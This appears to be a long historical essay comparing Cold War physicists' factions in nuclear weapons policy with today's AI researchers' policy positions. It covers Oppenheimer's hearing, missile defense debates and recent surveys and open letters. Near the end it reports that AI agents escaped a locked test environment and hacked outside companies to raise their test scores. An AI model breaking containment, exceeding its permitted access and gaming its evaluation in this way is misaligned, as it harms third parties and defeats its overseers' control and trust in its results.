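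Some of the evidence for this pattern was public at the time, and much of it appears in *Advice and Dissent*. The group that Foster misquoted thought engineers could design a better defense for the Minuteman missiles, and MacDonald told the Senate much the same. The Jason scientists opposed the bombing of North Vietnam and offered the Pentagon a new technology to replace it. Primack and von Hippel saw these people as honest advisers whom officials had misused. Wilson would put more of the responsibility on the advisers.

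The pattern alone does not show that anyone was serving a contractor. A scientist might want research to continue because a defense could work one day, or because the Soviet Union might find one first. Contractors would also have earned far more from a $20 billion deployment than from studies, so an adviser who only wanted to enrich them would have had reason to support it. But the laboratories and consulting groups that employed the advisers depended on research funding, so a recommendation to keep studying a problem benefited them.

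Wilson also charges that these advisers kept disarmament out of serious discussion. They argued that nobody could verify it and that it would be dangerous even if everyone complied at first, because a country that later built ten nuclear weapons in secret would have a monopoly. Ten more would hardly matter if each country already had a thousand. Wilson remarks that this argument was very convenient for military research organizations.

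The arms controllers' worry could be right even though it was convenient. The consultants of 1946 shared it, and the control school had lost its influence by 1947, well before anyone could build a career in arms control. The arms controllers did not take disarmament off the agenda, though they may have helped to keep it off in the 1960s.

### The evidence on Bethe and Garwin

In January 2026 Wilson published an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about how Bethe and Garwin had "served the missile defense system they publicly criticized". The Bulletin also ran four replies, by von Hippel, the security specialist Herbert Lin, the historian Barton Bernstein and Garwin's son Tom, who titled his "Senseless obloquy".

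Some of the defenders were close to the two men. Von Hippel had worked with both, and in *In Memoriam* (2005) he and Garwin had praised Bethe as a "citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race". *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) similarly portrays him as a man who first designed bombs and later warned presidents and the public about them. Wilson argues that the design work and the warnings overlapped.

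Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, makes a detailed case against Wilson's handling of the evidence. His strongest evidence is a letter that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969, opposing Safeguard on grounds of cost, effectiveness and need. Garwin disclosed his defense work on the first page, writing, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." Wilson gave the letter one sentence. But the letter does not show what readers of Scientific American knew in March 1968, and it concerns Garwin's technical work, not his income.

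Bernstein also checked some of Wilson's documents:

- In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote that there "may be valid arguments" about a missile defense of the time. Wilson reported that there were.
- Wilson has Bethe recommending $335 million for missile defense that year. Bernstein finds the letter ambiguous and thinks Bethe may have been supporting a cut of $63 million.
- In October 1965 an advisory panel recommended design work and continued research. Wilson quoted it accurately but left out its warning that deployment might be "to the long-term net disadvantage of the United States".

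The first is a small slip, but the third matters more because it was the panel's reason for stopping short of deployment. Bernstein suggests that the panel's members were divided and gave supporters of missile defense only part of what they wanted. He offers this as a possibility that Wilson should have investigated, and he does not prove it either. The omitted warning also fits Wilson's pattern well, since the panel advised against rushing to deploy and in favor of more development.

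Bernstein's strongest objection is to Wilson's claim about why Bethe and Garwin agreed to changes in their 1968 article. Wilson admitted that their reasons were hard to determine, but concluded that they "seem to have calculated" that they could publicly oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders. Bernstein asks what evidence there is of any calculation. He also points out that the article left some room for a light defense, and that the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in a 1980 book about Bethe, had noted the article's statement that such a system might protect a missile site. If Bethe and Garwin did support limited defenses, attentive readers could have found a hint of it in print.

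Bernstein doubts that Garwin consulted for any outside defense contractor after 1952. That would remove one financial motive, though Garwin's employer, IBM, was also a military supplier. Bethe did have financial ties to defense contractors, and Bernstein complains that Wilson assumed these ties shaped Bethe's views without showing how. Other historians cannot easily check, because the government has closed Bethe's papers for national-security reasons. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies of the papers online.

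Later in life, Garwin spoke openly about Bethe's weapons work, for instance in *The Secret Hans* (2006), a talk for the centenary of Bethe's birth. But that was almost forty years after the missile defense debate, too late to help anyone judge the two men's advice during it.

Wilson's argument is more convincing about results than about motives. He told the Harvard Gazette that the scientists had served forces they claimed to oppose "sometimes without realizing they were doing it", a claim that doesn't depend on their having deceived anyone. The advisers usually argued against missile defense by saying that better offensive weapons could defeat it, and the United States then built those weapons. Von Hippel himself writes in the Garwin obituary that fear of missile defenses led to the deployment of multiple-warhead missiles. The 1972 treaty stopped most of the defenses, but the missiles designed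 to overwhelm them stayed in service.

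## How a scientist's school affected access and credibility

In 1968 Bethe attacked a missile defense system in print and continued to advise the government about weapons. Oppenheimer had lost his security clearance in 1954, and the charges against him included opposition to the hydrogen bomb, which Bethe had also opposed. A scientist's school therefore did not determine whether he kept his access to government. It mattered when his views displeased one of the several people and agencies in Washington that controlled that access.

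### Who controlled access

For some years Oppenheimer had access to nearly all classified information. In 1953 William Borden, a lawyer who had run the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, warned the FBI about him. His letter, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer* (Borden, 1953), listed the National Security Council, the Central Intelligence Agency and all the armed services among the places where Oppenheimer had access, which covered most new weapons and at least the outline of the war plans. Different officials had granted different parts of this access, and each could revoke the part he had granted.

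The president appointed the members of the top committees. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, names the eighteen members of the first President's Science Advisory Committee. They include Bethe, Rabi, Wiesner and Zacharias, but not Teller or Lawrence. York came closest to representing Teller and Lawrence's side because he was running Livermore at the time, and he later became a critic of the arms race.

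An adviser also needed a clearance. The AEC decided who could see atomic secrets, relying largely on FBI files, but the armed services controlled access to their own information. Air Force leaders barred Oppenheimer from their advisory panels and secrets while the AEC still trusted him, as Holbrow recounts in *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (2006).

Much of the work needed a sponsor, usually one of the armed services, to pay for it and receive the results. In the "summer studies" of the early Cold War, a few dozen leading scientists, mainly physicists, spent two or three months on one large defense problem. The sponsor's question could be very narrow. In 1948 the AEC and the Air Force asked Project Lexington whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was feasible, and the director would not let the group consider whether one was desirable. The group answered yes, noting only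 that "crashes may occur, and the site of the crash will be uninhabitable".

A sponsor could also suppress a study whose advice it disliked. The Navy had lost its large aircraft carrier program in 1949 and wanted new ideas, so in 1950 it adopted everything Project Hartwell recommended for protecting ships on the way to Europe. The next year Project Vista, a study at Caltech, proposed small atomic weapons for the Army. Its Air Force sponsors wanted the same uranium and plutonium for their long-range aircraft's bombs, and they were furious to learn that Oppenheimer had advised the group. They refused to accept the report and had every copy destroyed or sent to the Pentagon, where the copies disappeared. The scientists could not appeal to outsiders because their proposals were secret.

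Without classified information, even a famous scientist could be wrong about basic facts. In a July 1953 Foreign Affairs essay on the arms race, quoted in an online history of his security case, Oppenheimer complained that General Groves and another leader of the wartime bomb project had publicly doubted the evidence about Soviet atomic weapons. They had left the government and had not seen that evidence, so he called their advice "unavailing". He wanted officials to publish rough figures so that outsiders could argue sensibly. By the end of the year, he had lost his own access to classified information.

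Scientists could also gain access through Congress, because committee chairmen chose their own witnesses. The executive branch could keep its secrets from a witness but could not stop him from testifying. Lawrence and Alvarez had gone to Congress in October 1949 to bypass the GAC, and critics of missile defense did the same twenty years later to bypass the Pentagon.

### Which school was heard, and when

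| Years | School with the best access | How it was heard | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Control | A State Department panel, and lobbying in Congress | Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan |
| 1947–49 | Finite containment | The General Advisory Committee | The hydrogen bomb decision |
| 1950–57 | Military superiority | Strauss, the Air Force and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Sputnik and the new science advisers |
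| 1957–68 | Finite containment | The President's Science Advisory Committee | Vietnam, missile defense and Nixon's election |
| 1981–88 | Military superiority | Teller's contacts in the Reagan White House | The end of the Cold War |

The table makes the third period look more one-sided than it was. Physicists close to the finite containment school could still get officials to listen on warning and intelligence, where their proposals didn't require anyone to give up a bomb. On December 31, 1952, Truman approved the first stations of a radar chain across the Arctic, which a summer study at MIT had proposed and Air Force leaders had resisted. Oppenheimer had played a minor part in that study. In 1954 and 1955, just after Oppenheimer lost his clearance, James Killian and Edwin Land led a panel for Eisenhower that recommended reconnaissance from high-altitude aircraft and satellites.

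The military-superiority school used its own contacts effectively in June 1957. Lawrence, Teller and a Livermore colleague, Mark Mills, told Congress that more tests could produce "clean" bombs. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Representative Sterling Cole alerted Strauss to their testimony and to their plan to see Eisenhower. Within days, they made the same argument to the president. After Sputnik that October, Eisenhower had his own physicists who could explain what was wrong with the argument.

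The control school had no such friends. Levine reports Gilpin's judgment that its members spent a decade "powerless and outside" before returning as allies of the finite containment scientists. This fits Adler's account, in which scientists who favored disarmament agreed to support arms control as a temporary measure. But most of them did not return as advisers. The State Department refused Linus Pauling a passport in 1952, and a Senate subcommittee questioned him in 1960 about his petition against nuclear tests. In April 1962 he picketed the White House over testing and then went inside for a dinner honoring Nobel laureates. The White House was by then willing to invite him, but Kennedy took technical advice from Wiesner.

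### The case against Oppenheimer

Strauss had opposed Oppenheimer on nearly every major question before the AEC. He also had a personal grievance, because at a 1949 congressional hearing Oppenheimer had publicly mocked his objections to exporting radioactive isotopes. Eisenhower made Strauss his adviser on atomic energy in March 1953 and chairman of the AEC in June. Strauss told the president that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

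An executive order of April 1953 had also tightened the rules for government employees. Loyalty was no longer enough, and their employment had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". On November 7, Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of the facts, and an AEC security official called his charges "a rehash of old stuff". But Eisenhower's staff feared what Senator Joseph McCarthy would do if he learned that they had ignored the letter. On December 3 the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and classified information.

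Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, hoped Oppenheimer would resign quietly. They showed him the charges on December 21 and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. He went to a lawyer's office, which the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request. He refused because resigning would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

The formal charges followed on December 23 in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). They dealt mostly with the years before 1943, when Oppenheimer belonged to left-wing groups and had many Communist friends and relatives. The most damaging charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused outright but waited months before telling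 security officers. He then invented a story about three approaches and withheld Chevalier's name until General Groves ordered him to give it.

Nichols's last charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds, had claimed that it was not feasible, and had kept opposing it after Truman's decision. Nichols also accused him of sending the GAC's report to senior Los Alamos staff to turn them against the project, and of persuading other scientists not to join. The charge that Oppenheimer had called the bomb unfeasible seems inconsistent with the GAC's "better than even" odds, which Nichols quoted in the same paragraph.

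### The hearing and the votes

A three-man board heard forty witnesses in secret between April 12 and May 6, 1954. Strauss had picked its members: Gordon Gray, a university president, Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. They spent the week before the hearing reading the files with Roger Robb, a trial lawyer Strauss had hired to present the case. No one from the defense was present. Robb got his security clearance in eight days. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had decided in February not to ask for one, and when he changed his mind in late March, Nichols told him it was too late. During the first half of 1954, an FBI agent carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb, many of them about Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

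Robb had a recording of what Oppenheimer told Colonel Boris Pash, a security officer, in 1943. Under questioning, Oppenheimer accepted that he had told Pash "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies". Some hostile witnesses spoke more about his advice than his past. Kenneth Pitzer, a chemist, did not rate Oppenheimer's importance very highly, explaining that "I have disagreed with a good many of his important positions". Wendell Latimer, another chemist, wondered what gave Oppenheimer such power over other scientists.

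Teller testified on April 28 that he had always assumed Oppenheimer was loyal (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). But he had found Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray asked whether clearing Oppenheimer would endanger the country, Teller said he saw no reason to deny clearance on grounds of intent, but on grounds of "wisdom and judgment, as demonstrated by actions since 1945", he thought it wiser not to grant it. Those actions were mainly advice on policy, so Teller was in effect treating bad advice as a security risk.

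On May 27 the board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, though all three members found him loyal and discreet. Papers Past reported in June that the majority, Gray and Morgan, gave four reasons: disregard for security requirements, susceptibility to influence, disturbing conduct over the hydrogen bomb, and a lack of candor in his testimony. They accepted that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the bomb after Truman's decision, but held that the work would have gone faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. TIME's *THE ATOM* also quoted their concern that his advice had not always served "the strongest offensive military interests of the country". The magazine took this to mean his campaign for air defense. Schilling noticed that Gray and Morgan were assuming an adviser ought to favor offensive weapons. Teller's advice went just as far beyond physics but would have met that standard.

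Evans dissented. He thought Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947, when the AEC had cleared him, and that the decision would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

On June 29, one day before Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired anyway, the AEC voted four to one against restoring it. The commission based its decision on "fundamental defects" of character and on his continuing contact with Communists, especially his two meetings with Chevalier in Paris the previous December (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The majority wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb and that neither they nor Gray's board had given it any importance. But the board clearly had, and even the commission's six examples of bad character included Oppenheimer's failure, during the 1949 debate, to report Seaborg's letter in favor of going ahead with the bomb.

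Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the commission, dissented. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) called Oppenheimer's lies about Chevalier inexcusable but noted that he had admitted them to the FBI in 1946. Smyth added that eleven years of surveillance, helped by "powerful personal enemies", had not shown that Oppenheimer gave away any secrets. He also doubted that Oppenheimer had meant to suppress Seaborg's letter, since he had left it in the files he handed over. Smyth and Strauss, the only commissioners left from the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, had been on opposite sides then too, with Smyth opposing the bomb and Strauss demanding it.

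Oppenheimer's past gave his opponents grounds to remove his clearance, and several of them wanted to do so partly because he had advised against the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission had cleared him in 1947, when the government already knew most of what it knew about his past in 1953. But the other members of the General Advisory Committee had given the same advice and kept their clearances, and Rabi succeeded him as chairman. Oppenheimer would probably have stayed on with less influence, like Rabi, if his record had been cleaner. If he had supported the hydrogen bomb, he might still have had trouble, given McCarthy and the new executive order, but Strauss and the Air Force would not have been against him.

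In December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the AEC's decision on Oppenheimer's clearance. She found that the AEC had "failed to follow its own rules", but did not rule on whether he had deserved a clearance.

### What the hearing did to the two men

Oppenheimer lost his standing with officials but kept it with physicists. Physics Today reported in July 1954 that most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos had come out in his support. Bethe, then president of the American Physical Society, released a statement for its council warning that advisers would now be tempted to give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Oppenheimer kept running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In 1963 the AEC gave him its Enrico Fermi Award, which Teller had received the year before, but did not restore his clearance.

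Teller, by contrast, kept his full access to officials but lost standing with fellow scientists. At Los Alamos that summer, his old friend Robert Christy refused to shake his hand. Gray had assured witnesses that the proceedings were confidential, but the AEC published the transcript in June, so anyone could read Teller's testimony. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three members of the Joint Committee objected to the release, and two of them said that if the transcript was to be published, the hearing should have been public from the start.

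Wellerstein (2012), in *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)*, thinks physicists were too hard on Teller for testifying at Oppenheimer's security hearing. Teller's testimony takes up 18 of the transcript's 992 pages, and Wellerstein finds no sign that it changed anyone's vote. Oppenheimer's own testimony runs to 230 pages and did him much more harm. Teller had once worried about loyalty investigations himself, writing to Norris Bradbury in 1948 that he did not want to avoid a friend merely because the friend was a convinced Communist. Bradbury answered that this would be no problem, though the FBI would welcome the names of the two friends Teller had mentioned. Teller's testimony probably made no difference, but that did not excuse it. His colleagues minded that he had let a policy disagreement count against Oppenheimer's clearance.

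A scientist could win public support without the trust of officials. Pauling collected thousands of signatures while officials treated him as a suspect. Physicists had enormous prestige after 1945 but lost much of it during the Vietnam War. According to Bridger, nuclear physicists almost unanimously reported this loss in a 1981 American Physical Society survey. It affected both schools, since students who disliked weapons research saw little difference between a physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb and one who had designed it.

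### Teller and Reagan

Teller briefed Ronald Reagan on missile defense at Livermore in 1967, when Reagan was the new governor of California. In 1981 Reagan chose George Keyworth, a Los Alamos physicist whom Teller had recommended, as his presidential science adviser. Teller met with Reagan in September 1982 and urged him to support the X-ray laser, a Livermore project that would use a nuclear explosion in space to power beams against Soviet missiles. In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop a defense against ballistic missiles.

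Teller had far more access to the White House than credibility with other physicists. Bridger describes how older and younger scientists, who had been divided since Vietnam, united against the Strategic Defense Initiative, and some refused its funding. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work. Teller promoted the X-ray laser, which never became a weapon, to the White House. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought Teller was overselling it and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it.

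Historians disagree about how much Teller influenced Reagan's 1983 speech. Reagan already disliked relying on retaliation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had encouraged him that February to look harder at missile defense. Teller may have mattered more in 1967, when he described the idea to Reagan, who had not yet made up his mind about it.

### Did the government contain scientists or learn from them?

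The historian Paul Rubinson argues that American governments deliberately neutralized scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. His dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who made moral arguments. When opponents made technical arguments, officials promoted other scientists with technical arguments for the weapons. Sometimes officials took over their critics' arguments. Rubinson thinks scientists made this easier by presenting themselves as objective and apolitical, and he concludes that the government consistently defeated them. In his later book, *Redefining Science*, he writes that officials dismissed moral opposition as "emotional" and unscientific.

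Much of the record fits this. Nichols listed moral opposition first among Oppenheimer's grounds for resisting the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a test ban could cite Latter's cavity as a technical objection, and clean bombs let them claim to be worried about fallout as well. Safeguard's critics talked mostly about radar and decoys, perhaps because they had learned which arguments officials would accept. But the government was seldom united. The Navy welcomed physicists whom the Air Force shut out, and a White House committee worked for a test ban while the AEC worked against it.

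The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives a more encouraging account of the arms controllers. He treats them as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and policy goals, and whom others accept as authorities. They developed theories of how to make a nuclear standoff safer, which the American government adopted as the basis for negotiation. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the 1972 treaty on missile defense. The community consisted of several groups that had common rivals but disagreed about much else.

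Rubinson and Adler are partly measuring different things. Rubinson judges scientists by whether they achieved disarmament, which they did not. Adler judges them by whether their ideas shaped how governments managed the weapons, and he makes a good case that they did. The finite containment school appears to have failed by Rubinson's standard and been fairly successful by Adler's, while the control school failed by both. Neither account explains the military-superiority school's successes very well. Teller's side also had shared beliefs and a common project, and for long periods the government adopted its ideas instead.

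### What an official can do when experts disagree

Schilling listed at least seven procedures officials could use when experts disagreed. The first was to find out whether politics had influenced the technical advice. Another, the "principle of least harm", was to ask what would happen if each expert were wrong and choose the course whose failure would do the least damage. He applied this principle to the hydrogen bomb.

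Both procedures are harder to follow than they seem. The official would need to know a good deal of physics to see that Latter's work on cavities was sound but the conclusions people drew from it were not. The principle of least harm requires judging which outcome is worst, and the schools disagreed about that. Strauss most feared a Soviet monopoly, while Conant most feared a world armed with weapons of genocide. An official who applied the principle would therefore side with whichever school shared his fears.

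Schilling had fewer suggestions for cases where the experts all agree. During the Second World War, German physicists concluded that no country could build an atomic bomb before the war ended. Some later said that politics had influenced this advice, but there was no rival group to tell the government so.

### Persuasion or selection

A school might gain access because its arguments convinced a leader, or because a leader who already agreed with it sought advisers. *Scientists as Policy Advisers* supports a version of the second explanation by quoting the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky, who thought the scientific elite's influence was partly an illusion. In his view, officials who were unsure of themselves had temporarily borrowed the scientists' public authority and would turn to other groups as their priorities changed.

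Many of the best-known episodes fit either explanation. Eisenhower came to favor a test ban, as his science advisers did, but he had his own reasons. He had said of nuclear war that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The control school's success in early 1946 is just as ambiguous, because Truman had committed the country to seeking international control before Oppenheimer's panel met.

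The best evidence that advisers could persuade leaders comes from leaders who changed their minds or listened to people they had not chosen. Kennedy, for example, reversed his position on missile defense. In February 1953 Eisenhower read a report by a disarmament panel that Oppenheimer had chaired for the previous administration. The report, which called for candor with the public about the arms race, impressed him greatly. By July he was telling reporters that the government should be franker, which horrified Strauss, whom he had picked himself. Strauss went to great lengths to keep Oppenheimer away from the president, evidently because he thought Oppenheimer could change Eisenhower's mind.

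Advising the government sometimes changed a scientist's views. Wiesner said that he first became involved in disarmament as a member of Eisenhower's science committee. He had just directed the staff of a 1957 civil defense study, which convinced him that nobody could protect the population in a nuclear war. If access to secret studies turned some scientists into arms controllers, their agreement does not show that presidents chose them for their views.

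The hydrogen bomb decision is evidence against the idea that scientists gained influence by persuading presidents, or at least shows the limits of persuasion. The GAC's members had official appointments and clearances, and all eight who gave advice agreed, but Truman rejected it. Reagan's choice of advisers is the clearest case of a president selecting scientists who already shared his view, since the objections of most physicists made no difference to him.

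Nixon's experience shows that presidents could not always pick scientists who agreed with them. His first science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the GAC's majority annex in 1949. Several members of the committee DuBridge oversaw later opposed the supersonic airliner and missile defense, some of them publicly. In 1973 Nixon abolished both the adviser's post and the committee, which suggests that he could not secure agreement through appointments alone.

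## Whether AI researchers in policy form comparable factions

AI researchers argue in essays, open letters and podcasts about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Their views are easier to compare than those of the physicists of 1949, who argued about the hydrogen bomb almost entirely in secret. Several writers have already classified the AI researchers' views. In this section, a faction is a group of researchers who share a policy position and have advised, lobbied or petitioned a government about it. This definition excludes officials, commentators and executives who were never researchers.

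### How others have sorted them

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) described doomsayers, reformers and warriors. Doomsayers feared that AI would one day wipe out humanity. Reformers worried about harm already under way, such as racist policing and software that marks down women's résumés. Warriors saw AI as a contest for national power, chiefly with China. Schneier and Sanders openly sided with the reformers, whereas Gilpin had not stated his sympathies.

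They distinguished doomsayers from reformers partly by time, since doomsayers looked to the far-off future. That distinction no longer fits well, because some researchers now warn of catastrophe in the near future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did AI research for years before founding the company, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

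*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, presented in 2026 by Amadori, Behrens and two colleagues, sorts experts by what they predict. Under the "dominance" doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to disarm everyone else easily. Under the "extinction" doctrine, the technology will be just as powerful, but its builders will lose control of it. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI will take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power. All four writers work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, or for the AI company Conjecture.

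This scheme captures the disagreement between the first two groups well, since they differ mainly over whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence in time. It is weaker on the third group, which contains both optimists and pessimists. It also sorts forecasts rather than policies, and people who share a forecast can still favor different policies. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the doctrines.

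Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at whom researchers work with. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords into safety (deception, loss of control) and ethics (bias, accountability). Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with about half if authors had paired up at random.

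The division is narrower than this figure suggests. The share was 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors. These three percentages are consistent only if the calculation left out authors whose papers matched both sets of keywords. Those authors made up 51 percent of the network. Specialists in safety and ethics mostly avoid each other, but about half the researchers who publish repeatedly on these subjects do some work in both.

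### What the surveys show

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested for factions more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

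| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
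| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concluded that the experts held one of two worldviews. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and they tended to think the risks were overstated, people could switch off a misbehaving system, and AGI should come soon. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent and wanted more caution.

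The answers are correlated, but they don't show two separate camps, because the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried. At least a fifth of the sample must also have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that those risks are overstated, because the shares agreeing with each statement, 77% and 43%, add up to 120%. The safety researchers look distinct in the table, but their averages are all exact sevenths, so they apparently come from only seven people, most of them probably from the one Cambridge fellowship that supplied most of the survey's safety researchers.

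Field suggested that some skeptics did not know the safety literature. Only 21 percent of the sample knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term better tended to be less skeptical, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave participants a short text on AI risk, their views hardly changed.

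How worried AI researchers appear depends a lot on how a survey words its questions. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI authors in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked about probabilities instead. By Field's summary, roughly 40 percent saw more than a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic outcome. Both results can be true, because a researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about disinformation. Many may also have changed their minds since 2023, since AI can now do much more.

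Where people work seems to matter too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 long interviews about AI that improves itself. Researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed the possibility with colleagues, with their superiors' encouragement, while academics were skeptical. But the interviewees converged on treating automated AI research as a high-priority risk, because it would speed up all other risks. They also doubted that governments could enforce "red lines" and preferred rules requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

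Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and compared the reasoning behind opposing pairs. The speakers disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values. For example, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks AI poses almost no existential risk, while computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do.

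The method may miss some disagreements about values, because people leave values unstated more often than facts, and the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76 percent of the conclusions in the whole collection. If the finding holds, AI researchers differ from the physicists in what they disagree about. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about the technology itself, while Bethe and Teller agreed on the physics of hidden tests but disagreed about the Soviet government.

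None of these surveys included a question about what a country should do if a rival might build a dangerous technology first. That was the question that divided the physicists, and AI researchers have given several answers to it in their own statements.

### Prohibit it

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Under the wording quoted by Asia Times, governments should not lift the ban before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can be done "safely and controllably". The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic,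 Google DeepMind and Meta.

The control school had to persuade governments to give up a weapon that worked for whoever owned it. The prohibitionists have an argument the control school lacked, because they think superintelligence would endanger its builder too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The reasoning can be put in a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the winner of a race loses control of what it built, *D* the damage if that happens, and *V* the value of winning if it does not. A country is better off if everybody stops than if it wins the race whenever

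*q* × *D* > (1 − *q*) × *V*

If *q* is one in ten, a government has reason to stop only if the disaster would be more than nine times as bad as victory is good. Most people would consider extinction far worse than that. At Hinton's estimate of 50 percent, the disaster only has to be worse than victory is good. A government that thinks *q* is close to zero, as LeCun does, has no such reason to stop.

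This gives a country a reason to want a ban that everyone obeys, but not a reason to stop alone. If a rival builds superintelligence anyway, the country that held back runs the same risk of disaster and also loses the race. So each government still needs assurance that the other is holding back, and the same problem defeated the 1946 plan. The consultants who drafted that plan could at least treat a national uranium mine as a "red light". A data center is a less clear warning because, like a power reactor, it also has ordinary uses. The chips that train a dangerous model also run everyday products.

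Like Pauling's 1957 petition against nuclear tests, the statement does not propose a way to check compliance. The statement's signers could fairly reply that governments have to want a ban before anyone will design one in detail. The requirement of scientific consensus is also stricter than it looks, because researchers disagree so much about superintelligence that a ban on these terms might last for decades.

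### Slow it down and check

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, trying to raise their scores on a security test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By August 2 the statement had 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who once held that post and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

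The lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI endorsed the idea too, but its reply put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, supported some preparation but complained that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many different policies.

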